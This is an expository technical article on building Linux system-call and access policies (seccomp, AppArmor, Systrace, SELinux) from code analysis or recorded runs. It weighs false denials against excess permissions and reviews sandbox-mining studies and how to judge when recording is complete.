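# Deriving system-call policies automatically from program analysis or recorded runs

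## What is a system-call policy, and why derive one automatically?

A system-call policy is a list of the requests that a program may make to the operating system. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the disk, the network card, the memory and the other running programs. An ordinary program can't reach any of these on its own, so it must make a request to the kernel, called a system call. On Linux, `openat` opens a file, `read` and `write` move data, `ftruncate` sets a file's length, `mmap` obtains memory or maps a file into it, `socket` creates an endpoint for communication, and `execve` starts another program in place of the current one. According to the Linux man-pages' *intro(2)*, a system call is an entry point into the kernel. The caller puts a number that identifies the call into one processor register and the arguments into others, then switches the processor into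 kernel mode, where the kernel carries out the request.

By default, Linux makes every system call available to every program, including calls the program never uses. *sysfilter* (DeMarinis, Williams-King and colleagues) counted 347 calls in Linux 5.5 on 64-bit PC processors. It also found that about 45% of the C and C++ programs in Debian's development distribution never use `execve`, which starts other programs, and about 65% never use `listen`, which a program needs to accept network connections.

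Removing unneeded calls limits the harm an attacker can do with a hijacked program. Programs in C and C++ can contain memory errors, and a carefully malformed input can exploit one to make the program run instructions of the attacker's choosing. Those instructions still need system calls to do much harm. Without `execve`, for example, the attacker cannot start a command shell. Removing calls also helps protect the kernel, where an attacker who exploits a bug can gain control of the whole machine. A program that cannot make a given call cannot use it to reach a bug in the kernel code that handles it, and DeMarinis and colleagues point out that attackers often find such bugs in rarely used parts of the kernel.

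Neither benefit prevents the hijack. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* makes a related point: "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." It describes filtering as a way to expose less of the kernel, and as one of several tools that people combine to build a sandbox.

### Two notations: seccomp and AppArmor

Linux has more than one mechanism for enforcing a system-call policy, and what the policy can express depends on which one the administrator picks. A policy might, for example, restrict a small web service that reads photographs uploaded by users and writes thumbnails of them.

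Seccomp, short for "secure computing", restricts which system calls a process can make. Kerrisk (2023), in *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface*, dates its first, much simpler version to 2005 and its current filter mode to 2012, and lists Chrome, Firefox, OpenSSH and Docker among its users. A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs each time the confined process makes a system call. The filter receives the call's number, a code for the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six argument values. It returns an action, such as allowing the call, logging it, making it fail with an error code, or killing the process.

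Administrators rarely write these filter programs directly. Docker and Kubernetes, which run programs in isolated containers, accept a JSON description instead. A short one for the thumbnail service, in the format of Kubernetes' *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp*, could look like this:

```
{
  "defaultAction": "SCMP_ACT_ERRNO",
  "architectures": ["SCMP_ARCH_X86_64"],
  "syscalls": [
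    {
      "names": ["read", "write", "openat", "mmap", "ftruncate"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW"
    }
  ]
}
```

The default action makes a call fail with an error, and the list names the exceptions. A working list would be longer, since nearly every program also needs calls such as `close` and `exit_group`, and the example assumes that the filter takes effect after the service has started. A policy that permits what it lists and denies the rest is called an allowlist. The Linux manual page *seccomp(2)* strongly recommends allowlists over lists of forbidden calls. Someone has to extend a list of forbidden calls whenever the kernel gains a dangerous new one, and attackers can often get round the list by expressing the same request differently. On 64-bit PCs, for instance, a second calling convention named x32 sets an extra bit in the call number, so a program can use it to evade a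 list that contains only the ordinary numbers.

A filter can also test an argument if the argument is a plain number. In the copy of Docker's source code on Code Climate, one rule allows `socket` unless its first argument equals `AF_VSOCK`, the address family for traffic between a virtual machine and its host. A seccomp filter cannot test a file name, because `openat` receives the name as a pointer, the address in memory where the name begins, and the filter may not follow pointers. The kernel's developers chose this restriction because another thread of the program could change the name after the filter checked it and before the kernel used it. As a result, a seccomp filter that allows `openat` at all allows it for every file that the service's user account can open.

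AppArmor covers that gap. It attaches a profile to a named program, and the profile lists files and other resources where a seccomp filter lists calls. For the thumbnail service:

```
abi <abi/3.0>,

profile thumbnailer /usr/bin/thumbnailer {
  /usr/bin/thumbnailer   mr,
  /etc/ld.so.cache       r,
  /usr/lib/**            mr,
  /srv/photos/**         r,
  /srv/thumbnails/**     rw,
}
```

After each path, `r` permits reading, `w` permits writing, and `m` permits mapping a file into memory as executable code, which is how a program loads its libraries. Two asterisks match everything below a directory. The profile is an allowlist too, so the service can read the photographs but cannot alter them, and it cannot open a password file anywhere. The profile has no `network` rule and no rule with an execute permission, so the service cannot open network sockets or start other programs. A line such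 as `network inet tcp,` would permit TCP connections over IPv4, and a `capability` line would let the service use one of the powers that Linux otherwise reserves for the administrator.

An AppArmor profile has no rules for most individual system calls. For example, it treats shortening a file with `ftruncate` as writing to it. A profile therefore does little to stop a program from reaching a bug through an obscure call. A seccomp filter, in turn, does little to protect one file from a program that is allowed to open others, so people who want both kinds of protection use the two together.

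They also differ when the confined program starts another one. Child processes inherit a seccomp filter, which stays in force across `execve`. An AppArmor profile specifies a mode for each program it allows to run. With `ix` the new program keeps the current profile, with `px` it gets its own profile, and with `ux` it runs without any AppArmor confinement. According to the AppArmor manual, a profile with `ux` in it "provides negligible security".

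### Why hand-written policies fail

It is hard to know what to put in either example policy, because most system calls come from code that the program's developer did not write. The thumbnail service's own source may contain a line that decodes a photograph and a line that saves the result. The calls behind those lines come from an image library, the libraries it depends on, and the C library, whose wrapper functions programs normally use to reach the kernel.

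These wrappers don't always make the system call they are named after. Since version 2.26, the `open` wrapper in glibc, the GNU C library, has used the `openat` call, according to the Linux man-pages. If a developer sees `open` in the source and lists `open` but not `openat`, the filter will block the program the first time it tries to open a file. Similarly, the `fork` wrapper calls `clone`, and `exit` calls `exit_group`. The same wrapper may also make different calls on different processor architectures.

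Some differences in which system calls a program makes depend on the individual machine. A program can usually read the time without a system call, because the kernel places code in each process that does this without entering the kernel. If the machine's clock hardware doesn't support this, the same function makes a system call instead. A program whose allowlist omits that call can therefore pass every test on the developer's computer and then fail on a customer's.

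A correct list also doesn't stay correct, because each update to the program or to any library beneath it can add a call or swap one for another. DeMarinis and colleagues illustrate the growth of software with `/bin/true`, a command that only reports success. It had zero lines of code in the seventh edition of Unix and about 2,300 in Ubuntu by 2012. Thévenon, Nguetchouang and colleagues (2024), in *B-Side*, conclude that a policy tailored by hand is very secure but hard to achieve and maintain, and that it takes an expert such as the application's developer. Even the developer may not know enough to write one, since so much happens inside libraries.

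One option is to write a single generic policy and apply it to every program. Docker ships one that disables around 44 of more than 300 calls, and its documentation describes the profile as "moderately protective". Thévenon and colleagues report that Android's filter blocks 17 of 271 calls, the Firejail sandbox blocks 15 by default, and the Linux packaging system Flatpak leaves 308 unrestricted. These policies are permissive because a list that must suit almost any program has to include nearly every call that some ordinary program needs. The thumbnail service therefore gets permissions that only a database or a web browser would use.

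Giving every program a tight policy without assigning an expert to each one requires a tool that derives the list of allowed calls. Such tools either record the calls a program makes in trial runs or examine its code for every call it could make. Policies from recorded runs tend to omit calls the program needs, while those from code analysis tend to allow calls it never makes.

### Three sets and two errors

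The *reachable set* contains the operations the code could perform according to static analysis, which examines code without running it. The *observed set* contains the operations the program performed in its training runs, the executions recorded to build a policy. The *intended set* contains the operations the program's owner wants it to be able to perform. Tools compute the first two sets, but the intended set depends on what the owner wants the program for, and usually nobody has written it down.

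A policy can be wrong in two ways. It can block an operation in the intended set, which is a *false denial*, or allow one outside it, which is an *excess permission*. If P is the set of operations the policy allows and I is the intended set, the false denials are I − P (everything in I that is not in P) and the excess permissions are P − I.

These definitions take the owner's wishes as the standard, but much of the technical literature does not. DeMarinis and colleagues write that their tool extracts the "developer-intended" calls, but it estimates which calls the program's code and libraries could make. In the terms used here, these calls form a reachable set, which can include a call because of a library feature that the developer has never heard of.

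The thumbnail service has one of each problem. In normal work it uses `read`, `write`, `openat` and `mmap`. If a crash leaves a half-written thumbnail, a recovery routine cuts the file back with `ftruncate` before the service tries again. This is rare and did not happen in any training run. The service also includes a crash reporter from one of its libraries, which opens a socket at start-up to contact the reporter's maker. The owner does not want this connection. The image library also has a function that can use `execve` to pass unusual file formats to an external converter, but the service accepts no such formats, so the owner has no use for it.

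| Call | Reachable | Observed | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read` | yes | yes | yes |
| `write` | yes | yes | yes |
| `openat` | yes | yes | yes |
| `mmap` | yes | yes | yes |
| `ftruncate` | yes | no | yes |
| `socket` | yes | yes | no |
| `execve` | yes | no | no |

A *mined policy*, which a tool builds from recorded runs, allows the observed set. Here it has one false denial, `ftruncate`, and one excess permission, `socket`. The policy from static analysis allows the reachable set. It has no false denials but two excess permissions, `socket` and `execve`.

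If a mined filter had the same default action as the JSON example above but omitted `ftruncate` from its list, that call would fail with an error that the recovery routine may not handle, and the damaged thumbnail would stay. If the filter killed the process instead, the service would terminate each time it tried to recover. Either way, the fault appears only after a crash, possibly months after the policy went into use. The Linux man-pages contain a warning about this kind of bug, which testing can easily miss in a rarely used part of the code.

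An excess permission causes no malfunction, so nobody complains about it. It matters once an attacker uploads a photograph that exploits a flaw in the image library. The mined seccomp policy lets the attacker open a socket, a first step towards sending files out. The static policy also lets the attacker start other programs, though these remain under the same filter. Thévenon and colleagues chose static analysis because they consider blocking legitimate calls unacceptable in production and allowing unnecessary ones tolerable. That ranking makes sense for a company that has to keep its customers' programs running, but an owner who worries more about theft than about a failed recovery might reverse it.

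In this example, neither list can be used to correct the other. `read` and `socket` are reachable and observed, while `ftruncate` and `execve` are reachable but unobserved. Any rule that uses only those two properties has to treat `read` like `socket` and `ftruncate` like `execve`, but the owner wants to allow only `read` and `ftruncate`.

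## How do learning modes and tracers turn runs into a policy?

In AppArmor's complain mode, which the manuals also call learning mode, AppArmor logs violations of a program's profile instead of blocking them. If the profile starts out almost empty, nearly everything the program does is a violation, so the log records the operations it used. An administrator can then turn the log entries into rules. Tools for other mechanisms work in much the same way, but they differ in how much detail they record about each operation and in who decides how broad a rule becomes.

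### One log entry in AppArmor

To profile the thumbnail service, the administrator runs `aa-genprof /usr/bin/thumbnailer`. If the service has no profile yet, `aa-genprof` uses `aa-autodep` to create a skeleton profile. According to *Building profiles from the command line*, a chapter of SUSE's Linux server manual, the skeleton contains at least the basic permissions most programs need. For some programs, `aa-autodep` adds more using `ldd`, which lists the libraries a program loads. SUSE calls this step static analysis, but it is shallow because `ldd` doesn't examine which system calls the code could make.

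Next, `aa-genprof` puts the profile into complain mode and writes a marker to the system log so it can later find this session's entries. It then prompts the administrator to start the service from another window and try as many of its functions as possible.

Suppose the administrator uploads a photograph and the service opens it. The log gains an entry like this one, in the format of an older AppArmor manual from Novell:

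```
type=APPARMOR_ALLOWED msg=audit(1789682639.184:20816):
operation="open" requested_mask="r" denied_mask="r"
name="/srv/photos/anna/beach.jpg" pid=27471
profile="/usr/bin/thumbnailer"
```

The service tried to read (`r`) the file. The profile had no rule for that, but complain mode allowed it. The entry also contains the time and the process ID.

When the administrator presses S for "scan", `aa-genprof` starts another tool, `aa-logprof`. It reads the entries after the marker and shows a question for each one that the profile doesn't cover. The administrator can accept the exact path, which adds this rule:

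```
/srv/photos/anna/beach.jpg r,
```

That rule is of little use, because the next photograph will have a different name. `aa-logprof` therefore has options for widening it:

| Option | Resulting rule | What the service may read |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | `/srv/photos/anna/beach.jpg r,` | One photograph |
| Glob with extension | `/srv/photos/anna/*.jpg r,` | Every `.jpg` file directly in Anna's folder |
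| Glob | `/srv/photos/anna/* r,` | Every file directly in Anna's folder |
| New, typed by hand | `/srv/photos/** r,` | Everything below `/srv/photos` |

Only the last rule, which is the one in the example profile above, would let the service do its job. To choose it, the administrator has to know two things the log entry doesn't show, that other users have folders too and that none of those folders holds anything the service shouldn't read.

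For some files, `aa-logprof` suggests an abstraction, a ready-made group of rules that many profiles share. In SUSE's example, the Apache web server reads `/etc/group`, which lists the machine's user groups. The tool preselects the `nameservice` abstraction and lists the exact path second, so pressing Enter adds the whole abstraction. SUSE recommends this choice because Apache reads the file to look up names. The abstraction also covers all later prompts about DNS lookups, and administrators can update it in one place if the machine's DNS configuration changes. However, a program that read one file gets all the permissions that name lookups might need.

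SUSE's manual also encourages broad rules in other cases. If an FTP server reads a single picture, the manual suggests allowing access to every JPEG file in the directory, and then more general access to the files the server offers. It advises more caution with wildcards in rules that grant write access.

The administrator can also choose Deny, which adds an explicit rule against the operation. The owner of the thumbnail service could use this to stop the crash reporter from opening its unwanted connection, but only if somebody recognises what the entry represents. If the program started another program, the administrator must also choose which profile the new one runs under.

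After the questions, `aa-genprof` reloads the profile, still in complain mode, and the administrator can try more of the program's functions. The *aa-genprof* manual page recommends repeating this until all functions run without violations. Pressing F for "finish" then switches the profile to enforce mode, in which AppArmor blocks violations as well as logging them. `aa-logprof` can read those log entries too, so an administrator who finds a false denial months later can add the missing rule from the log.

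### Servers that run for weeks

The administrator has to keep `aa-genprof` open throughout the test and can't reboot the machine until it ends. SUSE calls this *stand-alone profiling* and recommends it for small programs that run for a limited time, such as a mail client. It is less suited to a web server, which may run for months and do some of its work only at night or after a restart.

Administrators use *systemic profiling* for such programs. The administrator creates a skeleton profile for each program with `aa-autodep`, switches the profiles to complain mode with `aa-complain`, and lets the machine run for days or weeks, through reboots if necessary. Every so often, the administrator runs `aa-logprof` directly to go through the violations for all the profiles on the system. If the system has archived some of the logs from this period, the administrator must run `aa-logprof` on those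 too. Later rounds produce fewer questions because the profiles already cover most of what happens. The administrator then checks the profiles in a text editor and turns on enforcement with `aa-enforce`.

Systemic profiling has a better chance of catching rare operations, such as the thumbnail service's recovery after a crash. But if the machine is in real use, the log also contains whatever strangers on the internet made the server do during the weeks of profiling. SUSE leaves it to the administrator to decide how much to exercise the program, and it is hard to know how many runs are enough.

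### Systrace records the arguments of each call

Systrace, a tool for Linux, Mac OS X, NetBSD and OpenBSD, recorded system calls and most of their arguments, whereas AppArmor's entries describe files and other resources. *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (Provos, 2003) describes a small kernel component that intercepts each call and a separate program, the policy daemon, that makes the more complicated decisions. The daemon translates the arguments into readable text. It also turns relative file names into full paths and resolves symbolic links (files that point to other files), so that a program can't get around a rule by using another name for the same file.

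One line from his policy for a name server, a program that answers DNS requests, is:

```
native-bind: sockaddr match "inet-*:53" then permit
```

The policy allows the server to call `bind`, which attaches a socket to an address, on any of the machine's network addresses but only on port 53, the DNS port. A policy that listed only call names would have to allow `bind` on every port.

Systrace can generate a policy automatically during a training run. It compares each system call with the policy so far and adds a statement permitting any call the policy doesn't already cover. Nobody reviews these statements as they are added, so everything the program does during training becomes permitted. For the thumbnail service, that would include the connection made by its crash reporter.

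In interactive generation, the program stops when it attempts a call that the policy doesn't cover. A window shows the details, and the user can allow or deny that one call, add a statement to the policy, or terminate the program. Provos intended people to produce a base policy with an automatic run, then use the interactive mode to cover the parts of the program that the run didn't reach. Once the policy is final, Systrace can deny and log any call the policy doesn't cover without asking the user.

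Provos reports that monkey.org, a provider of Unix accounts in Ann Arbor with over two hundred users, used the tool to generate separate policies for about 250 applications. On average, a policy allowed 71 different calls.

Systrace still loses some information when it turns a call into a statement. It doesn't keep the order of calls, so a policy can't allow a program to open sockets only until it reads a private file. For `socket`, it translates the first two arguments and drops the third, the protocol, which Provos considered irrelevant on the systems he supported. He also designed the tool to treat some calls as equivalent for every user. Both `stat`, which returns facts about a file such as its size, and opening a file to read it become `fsread`. This keeps policies short, but a program that only checked a file's size during training also gets permission to read the contents.

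### SELinux generalises through labels

SELinux is another Linux mechanism for restricting programs. It labels every process, file and network port, and its rules define what processes with one label may do to objects with another. Like complain mode, SELinux's *permissive mode* logs violations without blocking them. The `audit2allow` command then turns the logged violations into rules.

Red Hat's *Security Profiles Operator*, a documentation chapter, includes a log entry from the database server Redis as it begins to use a network port. Without the fields that don't matter here, it reads:

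```
perm="name_bind" tclass="tcp_socket"
tcontext="system_u:object_r:redis_port_t:s0"
```

If the Redis process has the label `redis_t`, the matching rule is:

```
allow redis_t redis_port_t:tcp_socket name_bind;
```

The rule identifies ports by the label `redis_port_t`, not by number, so it covers every port with that label, even if Redis used just one of them. Similarly, if the service reads one photograph, the resulting rule covers every file with the same label, whatever its name and directory. The administrator doesn't have to pick a wildcard, because whoever assigned the labels already decided which ports and files a rule would cover.

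This works badly if a label is wrong. Suppose somebody copies a photograph into place for a service to use, and it keeps the label for users' private files. The service can't read it, SELinux logs a denial, and `audit2allow` proposes letting the service read files with that label. The service could then read the photograph, but also every other private file that its user account can open. Red Hat's *Allowing Access*, written for an older release, tells administrators to use `audit2allow` only if changing labels or Booleans, the on-off switches in the existing policy, hasn't solved the problem.

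According to the manual text in LinuxReviews' *audit2why*, the rules that `audit2allow` generates for denied operations only "might have allowed those operations to succeed", because some denials require a different kind of change to the policy. The manual also urges care with the output. With the option `-R`, listed in ManKier's *audit2allow*, the tool uses installed macros, which are named groups of rules and so can widen a policy much as AppArmor's abstractions do.

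### Recorders for containers

Recorders for seccomp usually keep only the name of each call. One such tool, `oci-seccomp-bpf-hook`, began as a 2019 Google Summer of Code project. According to a Red Hat article, the developers first tried `ptrace`, the interface that debuggers use, but found it too slow. They then tried reading seccomp's own log entries, but couldn't match entries to containers when several containers ran at once.

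They settled on eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs at chosen points inside the kernel. The container software creates the container's first process and pauses before starting it. During that pause, the hook attaches an eBPF program to the point where system calls enter the kernel, so it misses none of the early calls. The program records only the calls that come from the container. When the container exits, the hook writes a JSON profile like the one in the previous section. According to the README for containers' *oci-seccomp-bpf-hook*, that profile allows every call the container made and denies all others.

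The developers tested the tool on `ls`, the file-listing command. They recorded `ls /`, and the resulting profile let the same command run again. It wrongly blocked `ls -l /`, because the `-l` option prints more detail about each file and needs further system calls to do so. To repair the profile, they recorded the second command with the first profile as a baseline, and the tool added the new calls to the old ones. If the baseline explicitly blocks a call, the call stays blocked even if the container makes it during the new recording, so an owner has to block an unwanted call only once.

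The hook is still in use, though it doesn't seem to be changing much. AlmaLinux's *OCI Hook to generate seccomp json files based on EBF syscalls*, a package repository, shows an update to version 1.2.11 in April 2025. Red Hat's *RHSA 2026:36617*, a security update from July 2026, still ships 1.2.11, with a fix for a flaw in Go's networking library.

The Security Profiles Operator, an add-on for Kubernetes, can record profiles for seccomp, SELinux and AppArmor. The administrator creates a `ProfileRecording` object that selects containers by label. The administrator then starts the containers, lets them run, and deletes them, and the operator installs the finished profiles. It can record through the system's audit log or eBPF.

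A seccomp log entry in Red Hat's documentation gives the container, the program, the process number, the time and the name of the system call, `read`. It doesn't show which file the program read. The resulting profile lists only system call names, so it omits even the container and the process number.

By default the operator makes a separate profile for each copy of a container, but the administrator can have it merge these profiles. If three copies of the thumbnail service run at once and one calls `ftruncate` to recover from a crash, the merged profile lets all three use `ftruncate`. It also lets all three make any unwanted call that one copy made.

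Some permissions in these profiles don't come from the program. Kubernetes' *Having fun with seccomp profiles on the edge* (2023) demonstrates `spoc`, a command-line version of the operator's recorder, on a tiny Go program that calls `uname` to get the system's name from the kernel. The recorder captured 16 calls, 15 of them from the supporting code that Go adds to every program. `spoc` then added 68 calls that weren't in the recording, about four fifths of the final profile, including `mount`, which attaches file systems, and `execve`.

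The additions are needed because the software that starts a container applies the filter to itself shortly before it hands over to the program, and the filter has to allow the calls that software makes in between. The program then keeps those permissions for as long as it runs. An option turns the additions off, which helps if the owner wants to combine the profile with a different base list.

The operator reached its first stable release, version 1.0.0, in June 2026, six years after the project began. CNCF's *Security Profiles Operator v1* (2026), an announcement from the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, reports a third-party security audit with no critical findings. In this release, the eBPF recorder limits how many files it records and how long their paths can be, so that a busy container can't exhaust the machine's memory. As a result, the record may be incomplete for a program that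 opens a very large number of files. The operator also now identifies a process by its start time as well as its number, because Linux reuses process numbers and the operator could otherwise look up details of an earlier process.

Kubernetes may take over part of the operator's work. A proposal would let it fetch finished profiles from a registry, a server that stores container images. According to CNCF, recording will remain in the operator.

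### Why rules go beyond the record

A policy that allowed only the exact operations in the log would often fail on the next run. Many programs create temporary files with random names so that they don't overwrite each other's. Provos gives the example of a program that asks for a file named `/tmp/confXXXXXX`, where the system replaces the six X's with random characters. In the training run the file is `/tmp/confJ31A69`, so Systrace writes:

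```
fswrite: filename eq "/tmp/confJ31A69" then permit
```

The program will probably never use that name again. After the training run, a processing step changes the statement to:

```
fswrite: filename match "/tmp/conf*" then permit
```

Now the program works, but the policy also allows it to write to `/tmp/config-backup`, which might belong to another program. Systrace also accepts regular expressions, which describe patterns more precisely, so a careful user could require exactly six letters or digits. That would exclude the backup file but still allow about 57 billion names (62 to the sixth power), only one of which appeared in the training run.

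The same thing happens with process numbers. SUSE's manual includes a prompt about the file `/proc/11769/attr/current`, where 11769 is the number of a running Apache process. Apache will have a different number after a restart, so a rule with the exact path would no longer match. One of the alternatives is `/proc/*/attr/current`, which matches the same file for every process on the machine.

Each wildcard covers operations that weren't observed. Some belong to the intended set, such as writing to the next temporary file, and would be false denials without the wildcard. The rest are excess permissions. Neither group appears in the log, so the log can't be used to tell them apart. Someone has to decide how much the pattern should match, based on knowledge of the program, or accept the choice built into the tool.

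| Tool | What a rule keeps | What it drops | Who decides how far it generalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppArmor's learning tools | Path or other resource, type of access | Time, process number, order | The administrator, choosing among suggestions |
| Systrace | Call and most arguments | Order, some arguments | The designer, through groups of calls, and whoever edits the patterns |
| SELinux with `audit2allow` | Labels of process and object, operation | File names, port numbers, order | Whoever assigned the labels or wrote the macros |
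| Seccomp recorders | Name of the call | All arguments, order | The makers of the recorder |

None of these tools records why the program performed an operation, so a connection that fetches an update and one that sends a private file to a stranger can leave the same entry.

Seccomp recorders produce the broadest rules, even though their users never choose a wildcard. The rules can't be limited to particular files by name, because a seccomp filter can't test file names. A filter could test the address family in a call to `socket`, but a recorder that saves only the system call's name has no record of which families the program used.

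### What happens during the recording

A policy can't protect anything while a tool is still building it. Complain mode and permissive mode allow violations by design, and according to Kubernetes, `spoc` observes calls without interfering with them. If an attacker takes over the program during recording, only ordinary file permissions and any other protections on the machine limit what they can do.

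Recording can also add an attacker's system calls to the policy. If an uploaded photograph exploits a flaw in the thumbnail service and starts a command shell during recording, the recorder logs `execve` like any other call, and the finished seccomp profile allows it. Provos says that automatic generation requires the application to contain no malicious code and to work only with harmless data. Otherwise, he writes, the policies "might permit undesirable actions".

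Recording can weaken other defences too. To record an SELinux profile on Red Hat's container platform, the operator gives the containers a special label that puts them into permissive mode. If the cluster checks containers against the Kubernetes security standards, the administrator must first set the part of the cluster where they run to the `privileged` standard, the only one that accepts a custom SELinux policy. That setting applies to every container there, including those that nobody is recording.

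An owner can avoid most of this by recording on a separate test machine with trusted inputs, but the recording will then miss operations that occur only in real use. Unlike the other tools, Systrace in interactive mode pauses the program at each new call until the user answers. This is safer than logging, but someone must be at the screen and know whether the call is legitimate.

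## When has a program been observed enough?

The obvious time to stop recording training runs is when further runs add nothing to the set of observed operations. Researchers have plotted the growth of that set for mail programs, phone apps and containers, and most of their curves flatten within minutes or hours. A flat curve can mean that the program has no further operations to record or that the tests have stopped reaching new parts of it.

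### Call sequences in a mail program

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, wanted to detect intrusions by noticing when a program departed from its normal behaviour. They recorded the order of system calls as well as their names. Their method slides a window along the recording and notes, for each call, which calls come one place later, two places later and so on. In their example, the recording is:

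```
open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close
```

With a window of four calls, the database contains patterns such as "`read` can come one place after `open`". If a later run has `open` in place of the second `mmap`, four of its 18 pairs of calls are missing from the database, a mismatch rate of 22%.

Forrest and colleagues mostly studied `sendmail`, a program that delivers email. They wrote 112 artificial messages to cover as many normal variations as they could think of, including very long, encrypted, forwarded and bounced messages. The messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six calls the database had only about 1,500 entries. New patterns appeared during roughly the first 3,000 calls and almost never after that. A system call new to the recording also creates new patterns, so the list of distinct calls must have levelled off at least as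 early.

This partly reflects how they built the database. Whenever a normal message produced a mismatch, they added the new pattern, so the finished database was bound to fit the messages they had sent. The flat curve shows that those messages produced repetitive system calls, but not what `sendmail` does with kinds of mail that nobody sent.

They did try one such case, a forwarding loop in which two accounts forward all their mail to each other. This is a configuration mistake, not an attack, but 1.6% to 2.3% of the patterns were missing from the database, depending on the window. A policy that enforced the database would have interfered with `sendmail` while it handled the mistake.

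*Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) collected normal behaviour both from artificial tests and from real users' mail. Artificial tests can include a rare case on purpose, but only if somebody thinks of it. A live recording can capture cases nobody thought of, though it may have to run for a long time before a rare one turns up.

### Letting a tool do the testing

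Designing 112 messages for one program is a lot of work. In 2016, Jamrozik, von Styp-Rekowsky and Zeller proposed having a tool generate the tests, a technique they called sandbox mining. (A sandbox is an environment that restricts what a program can do.) The tool explores the program, and the finished policy forbids whatever the exploration did not trigger.

*Mining Sandboxes* (Jamrozik, 2018) describes BoxMate, a prototype for Android. Its test generator, DroidMate, operates an app by pressing buttons and other screen elements while BoxMate records the app's calls to sensitive methods, the functions that give apps access to data such as the user's location or phone number. These calls go to Android's own software rather than directly to the kernel, but BoxMate turns them into an allowlist, as a seccomp recorder does with system calls. If the app later makes a sensitive call that isn't on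 the list, the sandbox stops it and asks the user whether to allow it.

Jamrozik tested 13 popular apps. DroidMate explored Snapchat for three and a half hours and the others for two hours each. The curve flattened in less than ten minutes for Snapchat, within an hour for ten other apps, and within two hours for the remaining two.

To look for false denials, Jamrozik wrote 18 scripts of ordinary use, such as opening a document in Adobe Reader or searching for a pillow on eBay. The sandbox stopped the apps twice, once when the eBay script logged in and once when the script for PicsArt, a photo editor, opened a picture on the memory card. DroidMate could not log in to eBay because Jamrozik had not given it a password, and it had not found the picture. Exploring eBay for another two hours probably would not have helped, since DroidMate still could not have got past the login page.

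Jamrozik also tried a finer policy that ties each sensitive call to the screen element that triggered it, so the policy could allow a call after one button press but not after another. The same 18 scripts caused eight interruptions under this policy. Snapchat's curve took more than an hour to flatten, and those of five other apps were still rising after two hours. He attributes most of the continued growth to his own method, which assigned background calls to whichever element DroidMate had used last.

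A recording can be long enough for one kind of policy and too short for another. If the thumbnail service handles a new photograph in each run, the list of system-call names may stop growing after a few runs, but the list of exact file paths will grow for as long as people upload photographs.

### The same idea for containers

In *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers* (2017), Wan, Lo and colleagues applied sandbox mining to eight popular Docker containers, including the web server Nginx and the databases Redis and MySQL. They ran existing benchmark programs against each container, recorded its system calls and built a seccomp filter from them. The number of distinct calls recorded levelled off within a minute for six of the containers and within two minutes for the other two. The filters allowed between 66 and 105 calls, compared with more than 300 in Docker's default profile.

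Wan and colleagues also mined a container that only prints a greeting. It made 24 system calls, and they consider that list complete because the program accepts no input. A Python program can potentially make any system call, so they installed a web framework in the Python container and tested that instead of mining the bare container.

To check for false denials, Wan and colleagues ran 30 use cases with each filter set to kill any process that made a forbidden call. The filters blocked no calls, but this gives limited reassurance because most of the use cases repeat operations from the training runs. All nine for Redis are commands that the Redis benchmark had already run. The database use cases create, insert, update and look up records, as the benchmarks did. Only four of the 30, which ask a web server for a page that does not exist, seem to differ in kind from the recorded workload. Wan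 and colleagues acknowledge that their use cases don't cover everything the containers can do and that other uses may give different results.

### How much a flat curve can hide

Jamrozik points out that a curve may flatten because the test generator has found all of the app's behaviour or because it can't discover any more. In a separate three-minute trial of 26 apps, DroidMate got stuck in Talking Angela, which opened with a message that had to be dismissed. DroidMate didn't recognise the OK button and kept clicking on elements hidden behind the message. A curve from that session would be flat almost from the start.

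Test coverage can level off while most of a program has still not run. Bao, Le and Lo (2018), in *Mining Sandboxes: Are We There Yet?*, ran five test generators on ten pairs of apps for an hour and measured what share of each app's methods (the functions in its code) had run. The best generator reached 27% on average. Four of the five got close to their own maximum within a minute, so their coverage curves were flat for most of the hour, with nearly three quarters or more of the methods still not run. Some of those methods may never run in practice, because apps often include large libraries and use only part of them, but the curve doesn't show how much of the remaining code matters.

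Bao and colleagues mainly studied whether mined policies catch malware. In a larger experiment, they used 102 pairs, each an ordinary app and a copy with malicious code added. They ran each generator on both versions for one minute and counted the copy as detected if it made a sensitive call that the original hadn't made. The best single generator, DroidBot, detected 68 copies. Adding a second generator raised the number to 77, and using all five did not raise it further. The generators evidently reach different parts of an app, so an owner whose curve has flattened could try a second generator before concluding that the recording is complete.

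Later work makes the 77 look less impressive. Bao and colleagues had used DroidFax to record the calls, but DroidFax also analyzes an app's code without running it. In *Exploring the Use of Static and Dynamic Analysis to Improve the Performance* (2022), da Costa and colleagues measured the two contributions separately. DroidFax's static analysis alone detected 43.75% of the malware in the dataset, and the test generators did worse without it. Bao and colleagues had therefore credited one-minute recordings with detections that came partly from static analysis.

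Handrick, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up*, then repeated the experiment with DroidBot on 4,076 pairs. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of malware detected, was 0.89 on the old set of 102 pairs and 0.54 on the new one. A large part of the drop came from one family of advertising malware, gappusin. The method missed 1,170 of the family's 1,337 samples, which means that in testing those copies made no sensitive call that the original app had not also made.

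Recording the original apps for longer would not have exposed those samples, because more recording can only add calls to the allowed list. It reduces false denials but never removes an excess permission.

A high detection rate also doesn't show that the recording was long enough. Suppose the original app can read the phone's identification number, but the generator doesn't trigger this during the one-minute recording. If the generator then triggers it in the copy, the experiment counts a detection, even though the difference has nothing to do with malware. In ordinary use, the same gap in the recording would cause a false denial. None of these malware experiments measured how often that would happen.

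### Estimating what is still missing

An owner can also use a set of recordings to estimate how many new operations will appear in the next run. One method is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If there are *n* runs and *s* operations that each appeared in exactly one run, the estimate is *s*/*n*.

Suppose the owner of the thumbnail service records 50 runs, and five operations each appear in only one run. The estimated rate of new operations is then 5/50 = 0.1 per run, or one new operation in every ten further runs.

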